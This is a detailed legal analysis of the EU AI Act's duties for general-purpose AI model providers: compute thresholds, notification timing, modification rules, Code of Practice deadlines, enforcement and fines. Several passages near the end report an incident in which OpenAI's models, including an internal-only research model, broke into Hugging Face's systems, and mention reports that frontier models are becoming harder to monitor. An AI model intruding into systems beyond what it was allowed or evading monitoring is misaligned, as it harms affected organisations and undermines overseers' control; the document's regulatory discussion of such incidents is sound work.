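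The lower figure is almost certainly right. The annex's more general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and parameters that are switched off add no operations. Erben and colleagues also use active parameters. The result may still look odd to a regulator, since developers choose sparse designs to get the abilities of a larger model with less compute.

**Distillation.** The exclusion for parent models probably has the largest effect of any item on the list. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens, which its developer uses to train a 20-billion-parameter student model. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24, and training the parent took 3.6 × 10^25.

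| What the developer counts | Total for the student model |
|---|---|
| Training the student only (the tokens are public) | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training the student and writing the tokens (the tokens are private) | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Everything, including training the parent | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under the annex, the first or second row applies, and both are below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate the tokens even if the tokens were private, because another developer could reuse them, but they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

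Some lawyers read the rule the opposite way. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the original model's compute counts towards smaller versions made by distillation or quantisation. That is a fair reading for quantisation, which stores the same parameters with fewer bits, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. For distillation, the reading conflicts with the annex, whose exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

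Some conflict remains, because the Guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider that sells a small distilled version of its own systemic-risk model can cite the annex. The Commission could reply that the small version is part of the same model and needs no separate count.

### Checking a provider's figure

Erben and colleagues distinguish two problems: a provider may report too little compute, or it may not declare a training run at all.

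To detect misreporting, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing several estimates of the same training run. The Commission could ask for the inputs to both formulas and derive a third estimate from the energy used in training, which providers must already document. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so only a large gap would be good evidence of misreporting; Erben and colleagues mention a factor of more than ten. That test is loose when a provider's compute may be within 20% of the threshold. The provider would also supply all the figures, so it could pass by falsifying them consistently.

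Cloud companies' billing records could provide independent evidence of training compute. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission may have no power to demand those records, and a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies. The records are also weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could volunteer them as proof of compliance.

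To find undeclared training runs, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keep a map of big computing clusters, or look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. Employees could also report violations under existing EU whistleblower rules. Logging built into chips would be more reliable than any of these, but the technology was not available when the study appeared in 2025.

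Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for routine use because it works for any training technique and does not require developers to reveal a model's architecture or dataset size. They would accept averages instead of logs for each chip, because complete logs would be unmanageable in a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some hardware fails about every half hour.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

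The same count is used to judge when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the company would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion further tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion, to exceed it.

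The European Commission made the criterion relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The consultation draft used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. On the example model, a company would have reached that figure by training on only 1.25 billion tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI later built its Tülu 405B model on Llama. One stage of that work, which trained the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a third of Llama's training compute.

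The criterion does not apply to the original provider or to companies working on its behalf. If the original provider trains its own model further, it adds the new compute to the existing total. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's programming interface, the Commission would decide case by case who modified it, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

If a modifier has not been told how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed figure. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose AI model.

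| Original model | Its training compute | Limit if the modifier knows or can estimate this | Limit if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier, close to the threshold | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic-risk model in the example | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic-risk model the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic-risk model that the Commission designated below the threshold | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

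In the first three rows, a company that lacks the information becomes a provider much sooner than one that has it. In the last row the effect is reversed.

Modifiers therefore usually have good reason to find out the original model's training compute, but the developer may not have to tell them. Providers document their computing resources for the authorities, but the European Commission's summary of the documents for downstream companies mentions the architecture, the parameters and the type and origin of the training data, not computing resources. A modifier that knows the number of parameters still needs the number of training tokens to use the architecture formula. It could ask the developer for that number before starting a large project, or try to estimate it.

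A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the new provider must also notify the Commission and carry out the safety duties of Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

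A modification can transform a model and still fall below the criterion's limit of a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's post-training of R1, for example, produced large gains in reasoning. If it took 20% of the total compute, it used only a quarter as much as everything before it, so another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed under the limit. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the criterion is only indicative, but the company could not have predicted this from the compute figure.

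The Guidelines also leave a gap for models just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the cumulative total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion it is not a provider. The first company's own model never reached 10^25. The Guidelines do not explain which company, if either, would have to notify the Commission.

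Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Guidelines specifies who must update a model's documentation after a change too small to create a new provider, even though fine-tuning on new data can introduce different biases and risks. The law firm thinks this implies that the original provider remains responsible. That could work when the modifier is a customer with a contract, but it is much less practical for an open model, which anyone can download and change without the original provider finding out.

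## When a model must be notified and when its duties begin

A developer whose model may enter the upper tier needs to distinguish three dates. Notification is the developer's report to the Commission, which can be due before training starts. Classification is when the model becomes a systemic-risk model, usually partway through training. Placing on the market is when the model is first supplied in the EU, often months later.

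Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 66 days. Suppose its developer has signed the Code of Practice, reserves the chips on 1 March and releases the model in the EU on 1 September. On the Commission's reading of the Act, these would be the main dates if the developer took the full two weeks to notify:

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
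| 1 March | The developer estimates the compute and reserves the chips | The two-week limit for notification starts |
| 11 March | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 15 March | The developer notifies the Commission | The two-week limit ends |
| 29 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | The model enters the upper tier and Article 55 applies |
| 12 April | The developer confirms its safety framework | The Code's four-week limit ends |
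| 15 May | Pre-training ends | Risk assessment continues during later training |
| 1 September | The developer releases the model | The full risk assessment, the model report and the lower-tier documents must be ready |

### The estimate and the two-week limit

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition for the upper tier or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52*, a web version of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to this deadline.

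*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains why the deadline is so early. Developers plan large training runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice tells the AI Office which models to expect and lets the provider start working with it. The recital describes this as especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because safety measures may be harder to apply after release.

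In its Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week limit applies. If it is below, the provider must monitor the model's actual and expected compute for the rest of its lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total passes or will pass the threshold. The Commission may also require notification during training if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold.

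The rules are less clear for a model that stays below the threshold but matches the best models. Article 52(1) applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, and the summary beside the European Commission's web text mentions both these capabilities and the compute threshold. But until a delegated act adds others, footnotes in the Guidelines list only two triggers for notification, which are passing 10^25 FLOP and modifying a systemic-risk model so heavily that the modifier becomes its provider. If the footnotes are right, a developer that trained a model this capable with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to meet the safety duties in Article 55 but would not have to notify the Commission. This developer would be safer notifying, because the article is binding and the footnotes are not.

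### What a notification contains

Article 52(1) requires the notification to include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the European Commission expects, in particular, a compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information. The developer in the example would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and state the formula it used, the number of chips, and their expected running time and utilisation.

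Providers must send their notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They can attach arguments that the model does not belong in the upper tier.

A provider that files only these two items does not tell the AI Office what the model can do, how safe it is or when it will be finished. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers also file the shortest and longest planned durations of training, and the inputs behind the estimate so that the AI Office can check it. A timetable with an expected completion date, which they also recommend, would help the AI Office prepare to examine the finished model. They suggest that developers predict a model's test results before the full training run, because poor predictions would be a sign that a developer does not understand how its model will behave.

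### A model planned just below the threshold

Suppose a smaller developer plans the run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the previous section, which could reach 1.04 × 10^25 within the permitted 30% error. The developer does not have to notify the Commission yet based on the estimate alone.

Whether this model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold depends on how the error is distributed, which the Guidelines do not address. If every figure within the margin were equally probable, the chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP would be about 8%, which few people would call reasonably likely. For an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the chance would be about 41%, and the developer would be unwise not to notify.

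Suppose pre-training ends in June at the planned 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On 1 September the developer decides to add a round of reinforcement learning that takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the expected total to 1.05 × 10^25. The extra training starts on 15 September and runs at a steady rate for 20 days, so the total passes 10^25 FLOP on 30 September.

If it "becomes known" on the day of the decision that the model will cross the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission by 15 September, the day the extra training starts. If the two weeks ran only from the actual crossing, the developer would have until 14 October and could release the model on 10 October without having notified the Commission. The earlier deadline is almost certainly correct, because the words about knowing in advance would have no effect if developers could always wait for the crossing.

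The deadline would have come even earlier if the developer had planned the reinforcement learning from the start. The Commission asks providers to estimate all the training compute they will use, including in later stages, so the first estimate should have been 1.05 × 10^25. This gives a developer near the threshold a reason to leave likely post-training out of its first plan. The "reasonably likely" standard limits this, since internal planning documents might show that the developer expected the extra training all along.

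### When a developer knows

Erben and colleagues approached the problem by asking what a developer knows at each stage of a typical project:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of training data, rough number of parameters |
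| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings |
| Commitment of resources | A few days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | First day | Actual use of the chips |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute |

One proposal is to require notification when the developer commits resources. By then the developer has a reliable estimate of the compute but has not yet used most of it. A commitment also tends to leave records, such as budgets and reservations, which the AI Office could check later. It would be much harder to prove what a developer's staff knew on a particular day.

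The study gives two different timings for this moment. The main text puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, as in the table, but the executive summary says developers typically finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks before. A provider that took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would do so on the day training started or later under the main text's timing, and one to two weeks before training under the executive summary's.

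Developers of the largest models know that they will exceed the threshold before they commit the resources. A developer that expects to use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be overestimating by a factor of three and still exceed the threshold, so it would probably know at the design stage. A developer planning a run the size of Grok 4's would know when it ordered the chips. The European Commission seems to accept that a plan can be enough to require notification. When the rules first applied, it expected notifications even from providers that were only planning to train a systemic-risk model for the EU market. The proposal by Erben and colleagues therefore works best for models near the threshold, where the developer may not know until it fixes the final configuration.

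Erben and colleagues acknowledge that notification before training has limited value for assessing risk. They suggest a more detailed submission after training and another when the model is final, but Article 52 requires neither. They also expect problems if developers start training models continuously, because there would be no single commitment of resources. In that case, they would require notification when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

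### When the upper-tier duties start

A model can enter the upper tier without a notification, because it is classified as soon as it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The European Commission expects the provider to comply from then on, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the Act the same way. The first model in this section would therefore enter the tier on 29 March, when its training run passed 10^25 FLOP, even if its developer had missed the notification deadline. If the Commission instead designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision.

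The Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and covers the provider's later work on the model, including changes after release. It excludes smaller experimental runs before the large one. The Commission treats all the resulting versions as one model. Providers should take some measures continuously and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

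In the example, the lifecycle begins on 11 March but the model does not pass the threshold until 29 March. The Guidelines do not specify whether Article 55 applies between those dates. In practice, the developer needs its security in place from the first day, because adding it during a training run would be hard.

A lower-tier model can also cross the threshold after its release. If the provider keeps training it and its total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider takes on the duties of Article 55.

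### Models still in development

The Commission's view that duties can start during training is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 applies the obligations "once" a model is on the market. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

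Some lawyers read these provisions literally. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery and colleagues, 2025) states that the Act does not cover models in research, development or prototyping before their release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as excluding pre-training and post-training that come before any deployment, internal or external.

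Other provisions support the Commission's position. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and recital 114 calls for measures along the entire lifecycle. Article 52(1) is stronger evidence because it can require a provider to notify the Commission before training ends, which it could not do if the Act did not apply until release. But Article 52(1) proves only that the duty to notify can start before release, and the safety duties could still start later.

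As a possible compromise, the safety duties could start at release but require the provider to show that it had assessed risks and protected the model during training. For a model that reaches the market, this would differ little in practice from the Commission's approach. The difference would matter if the developer abandoned the model before release, because it would then never owe the safety duties. It would also matter if someone stole the parameters during training, because the developer would not have to report the theft at the time.

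### Models used only inside the company

Some models are used only inside the company that develops them. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, but also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's examples of placing on the market include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in France would probably qualify, while one that only summarises staff meetings probably would not.

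The harder case is a model that helps its developer build other models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models it runs on. These improvements help Google serve its customers, but Google could have served them without AlphaEvolve. The Guidelines do not explain how much a service must depend on a model for the model to be "essential".

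Pistillo considers two main arguments for covering internal models. The first is that "placing on the market" could include a company's use of a model in its own business. Pistillo doubts this because it would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service", a separate term in the Act that covers AI systems a provider supplies for its own use.

Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive. Developers rarely use a model on its own, and instead build it into a system with an interface, tools and permission to act, such as a coding agent. A developer that gives such a system to its staff in the EU arguably puts the system into service there. Under recital 97, a provider that puts its own model into service as part of its own system has also placed the model on the market. The Act would then cover the model from the day the staff began to use it.

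This argument depends on use in the EU, so it would be weaker for a tool available only to staff in California. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. And if every internal system counted, recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes would cover very little.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the incident to argue that the Act may cover models that developers never release to the public. On a narrower view, the model would have to reach someone outside the company. For example, *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide by the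 law firm Weil, describes placing on the market as making a model available to others in the EU, but this is a general definition, and the guide refers readers to recital 97 and the Guidelines for examples.

Whether the Act applies to the model could depend on which pre-training run it came from. If OpenAI developed it from the same run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission would probably treat the two as versions of one model, which the Act already covers. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that it was still in development and that Article 2(8) excluded it.

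According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Office has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents in cybersecurity tests. The demand does not show that the AI Office considers internal models covered, because both companies also have models on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but might not require one for future incidents.

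### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no dates for a provider's safety documents. For providers that sign up, the dates come from the chapter on safety and security in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). These providers must write a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce systemic risks and which risks they will accept. They must also report on each model, giving the evaluation results and their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Similar models can sometimes share a report.

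A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission or at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. For the larger model in this section, the deadline is 12 April, long before its release in September. The developer of the smaller model notifies the Commission on 15 September and plans to release on 10 October, so its deadline is 26 September. If a model crosses the threshold after its release, the second deadline has already passed. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it.

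During training, a signatory runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of compute. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the model report by the time they release the model. A signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, but it must immediately provide an interim report. The interim report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe any important changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the full evaluation results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

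If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must reassess the model and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an already assessed one. It must review the framework at least once a year after release.

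The shortest deadlines are for serious incidents, and they run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. These limits apply throughout the model's lifecycle, so a signatory would have to report the theft of a systemic-risk model's parameters within five days even if it was still training the model.

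## The calendar of application and enforcement, and models already on the market

Providers of new models have had to meet the duties in both tiers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have longer to comply.

| Date | What changed for providers of general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Chapter V began to apply to newly released models |
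| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

### Why the duties came before the penalties

Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 for the Act, with exceptions. One exception brought Chapter V and the chapter on penalties forward by a year, but left out Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine model providers. The same exception covers only one article of Chapter IX, on confidentiality, so the investigative powers in Articles 91 to 93 of that chapter began on the general date, like Article 101. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows the same arrangement.

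Article 52 is in Chapter V, so the Commission could decide from August 2025 whether a model belonged in the upper tier. It could have designated a model that autumn but could not have compelled the provider to hand over documents under Article 91 until August 2026.

### The year without fines

The European Commission states in its Guidelines that the obligations applied during the first year despite the lack of enforcement. Some lawyers and journalists call that year a grace period, which is accurate only for enforcement. A company that was already training a systemic-risk model for later release was expected to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the rules began.

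The Commission relied on cooperation instead. It asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a systemic-risk model. According to the Commission's FAQ, the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not implement every commitment immediately. Mätzler describes supervision in that year as very cooperative.

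The Guidelines offer no further delay to providers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. From that date the Commission would enforce all the obligations with fines, taking into account the factors in Article 101. During enforcement, the Commission also plans to consider that external model evaluation is a young field with inconsistent methods. This allowance has no end date and could help a provider whose external evaluation is incomplete.

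### Fines for breaches in the first year

Suppose a provider released a model in October 2025 without publishing a summary of its training content, and still had not published one in August 2026. The breach continued after the Commission gained its powers, so the Commission can fine the provider. Under Article 101, the size of the fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, and the provider could argue that the months before August 2026 should not count.

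Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that ended before that date. For example, a provider might have had to notify the Commission of a model by 15 September 2025 but not done so until 1 December.

The case for a fine is that the duty was binding in September 2025 and the Act postponed only the means of enforcing it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, allows a fine within five years of the conduct. It makes no exception for conduct before August 2026, so the late notification would apparently be open to a fine until December 2030. An information request or another investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

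On the other side, Article 101 did not apply when the provider missed its deadline. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, and the Court of Justice has applied the principle against retroactive penalties to fines in competition cases. A time limit also only restricts a power, so it does not extend that power to earlier conduct.

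The case against a fine seems stronger, and the Guidelines are consistent with it because they refer to providers that were still not compliant in August 2026. The question affects few breaches because most of the duties are continuous. A provider that ignored them in the first year and kept its model on the market was probably still in breach when enforcement began. The exceptions are mainly late notifications, late incident reports and models that providers withdrew before August 2026. The Commission can also now ask a provider about its conduct in the first year, and a misleading answer would be a new breach.

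### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU, so one that launched in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that September does not get the extra time.

The European Commission gives older models the extra time "throughout their entire lifecycle". It treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so an update does not end the extra time. A new pre-training run starts a new model. The name the provider uses makes no difference in either case.

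| Case | Extra time until August 2027 on the Commission's approach? |
|---|---|
| Released in the EU in June 2025; the provider fine-tunes it and releases the result in March 2026 | Yes |
| Pre-trained by May 2025 but first released in the EU in September 2025, with no earlier version on the market | No |
| Pre-trained from scratch in 2026 and sold under the name of a 2024 model | No |
| A 2024 model that another company modifies in 2026, using more than a third of the original compute | Probably not for the modified version, which has a new provider |
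| A small model that the provider distils in 2026 from its own 2024 model | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because distillation can involve training a new set of parameters from scratch, which looks like a new model. But the Commission could count the result as part of the original model under its broad definition of a model.

The Commission's approach could produce an odd result for a provider that keeps improving an old model. Suppose a provider released a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2025 and adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 2026. The total is twice the threshold for the upper tier. Another company that made this change would become a provider, but the one-third criterion does not apply to the original provider. Its model therefore still counts as the March 2025 model and, read literally, the Guidelines give the provider until August 2027 to meet even the safety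 duties in Article 55.

The Commission could avoid this by treating the additional training as a second large pre-training run. The Guidelines describe a large pre-training run as the "foundational" one that builds a model's general capabilities, and this description arguably fits a second run larger than the first. However, the Guidelines do not set a size at which further training becomes foundational.

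The wording of Article 111 supports the Commission's view that updates keep the extra time. Paragraph 2 generally brings older high-risk AI systems under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Paragraph 3 has no such condition for models, though lawmakers could easily have added one. However, applying paragraph 3 depends on what counts as one model, which the Act does not define. The Court of Justice could decide that a heavily retrained version is a new model with its own release date.

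It is also unclear what providers must do for older models before August 2027. A 2025 copy of an FAQ by the European Commission (2025) states that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, which suggests that providers have no duties for them before then. *PPC Land's EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* also gives that date as the expected start of enforcement for older models. But Article 111(3) requires providers to take steps "by" that date, so they have to start sooner. The difference is unlikely to lead to fines, because the Act sets no interim target. It could matter if the Commission asked for documents about an older model in early 2027 and the provider replied that it did not have to prepare them yet.

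Providers do not have to retrain an older model or make it unlearn data if this cannot be done for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. A provider that withdraws an older model from the EU before August 2027 would probably never have to complete this work.

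### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone anything in Chapter V. The full list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 111(3), to the early start date for Chapter V, to the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or to the fines in Article 101.

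In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards for high-risk systems. Standards for general-purpose models were even further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). But model providers already had the Code of Practice to work from.

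The Omnibus did make some smaller changes that affect model providers. Article 56(6) previously allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The new version omits this power and only requires the Commission to assess the code and publish the result. Another amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the budget.

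The largest addition gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A chatbot from a large model developer is the obvious example. When it investigates such a system, the AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such inspections to check the model duties. However, the new rules allow the AI Office to use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from a chatbot inspection could apparently support a case about the model behind it.

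### Powers and maximum fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over model providers. It can request documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches.

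The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could face one of up to €15 million, three quarters of its annual turnover. For some fines relating to AI systems, the Omnibus applied the lower of the two limits to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. It made no such change to Article 101, although the Commission must still set a proportionate fine.

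The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers did. It allows the Commission to demand access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of how evaluators use the model. It can appoint outside experts after checking for any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

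Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can temporarily keep a model off the market even before it formally opens proceedings, and needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the rules.

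### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two groups of requests, one on the safety and risks of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second group was aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or published training summaries.

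A provider would be unwise to treat the AI Office's "Simple request for information" as optional because of its title. Article 101, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The new rules for AI systems let a company decline a "simple request", but Article 101 makes no such distinction for models.

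The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These may alert it to problems that providers do not report. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Commission officials, however, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

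In September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

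By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, which members of the European Parliament and researchers also signed. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers report about their compute and test results, since the strictest duties depend on those reports. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Just over 40 of its more than 140 employees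 are in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

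## How a developer can rebut the presumption

A provider that reports a model above 10^25 FLOP can, under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, include in the same filing "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments under Article 52(3), and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

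The Act contains little else on the procedure. The details come from general principles of EU law and from the Guidelines, in which the European Commission describes the evidence it expects and how it will assess that evidence.

### Filing the arguments

Only the model's provider can use this procedure. That includes a company that modified someone else's systemic-risk model so heavily that it became a provider itself. Such a company might argue, for example, that the model lost many of its general abilities when it was specialised for legal work. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII cannot use Article 52(2) and has to request a reassessment instead.

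The provider must present its arguments "with its notification", which often comes very early. In the timeline for the 400-billion-parameter model, the developer notified the Commission on 15 March, four days into a 66-day training run, so any rebuttal would have concerned abilities the model did not yet have.

This timing is hardest on a developer whose finished model performs worse than expected. Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines provide for new arguments after training, when the developer has real test results. The developer could send the results anyway, but Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to reopen the question.

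### Evidence and burden of proof
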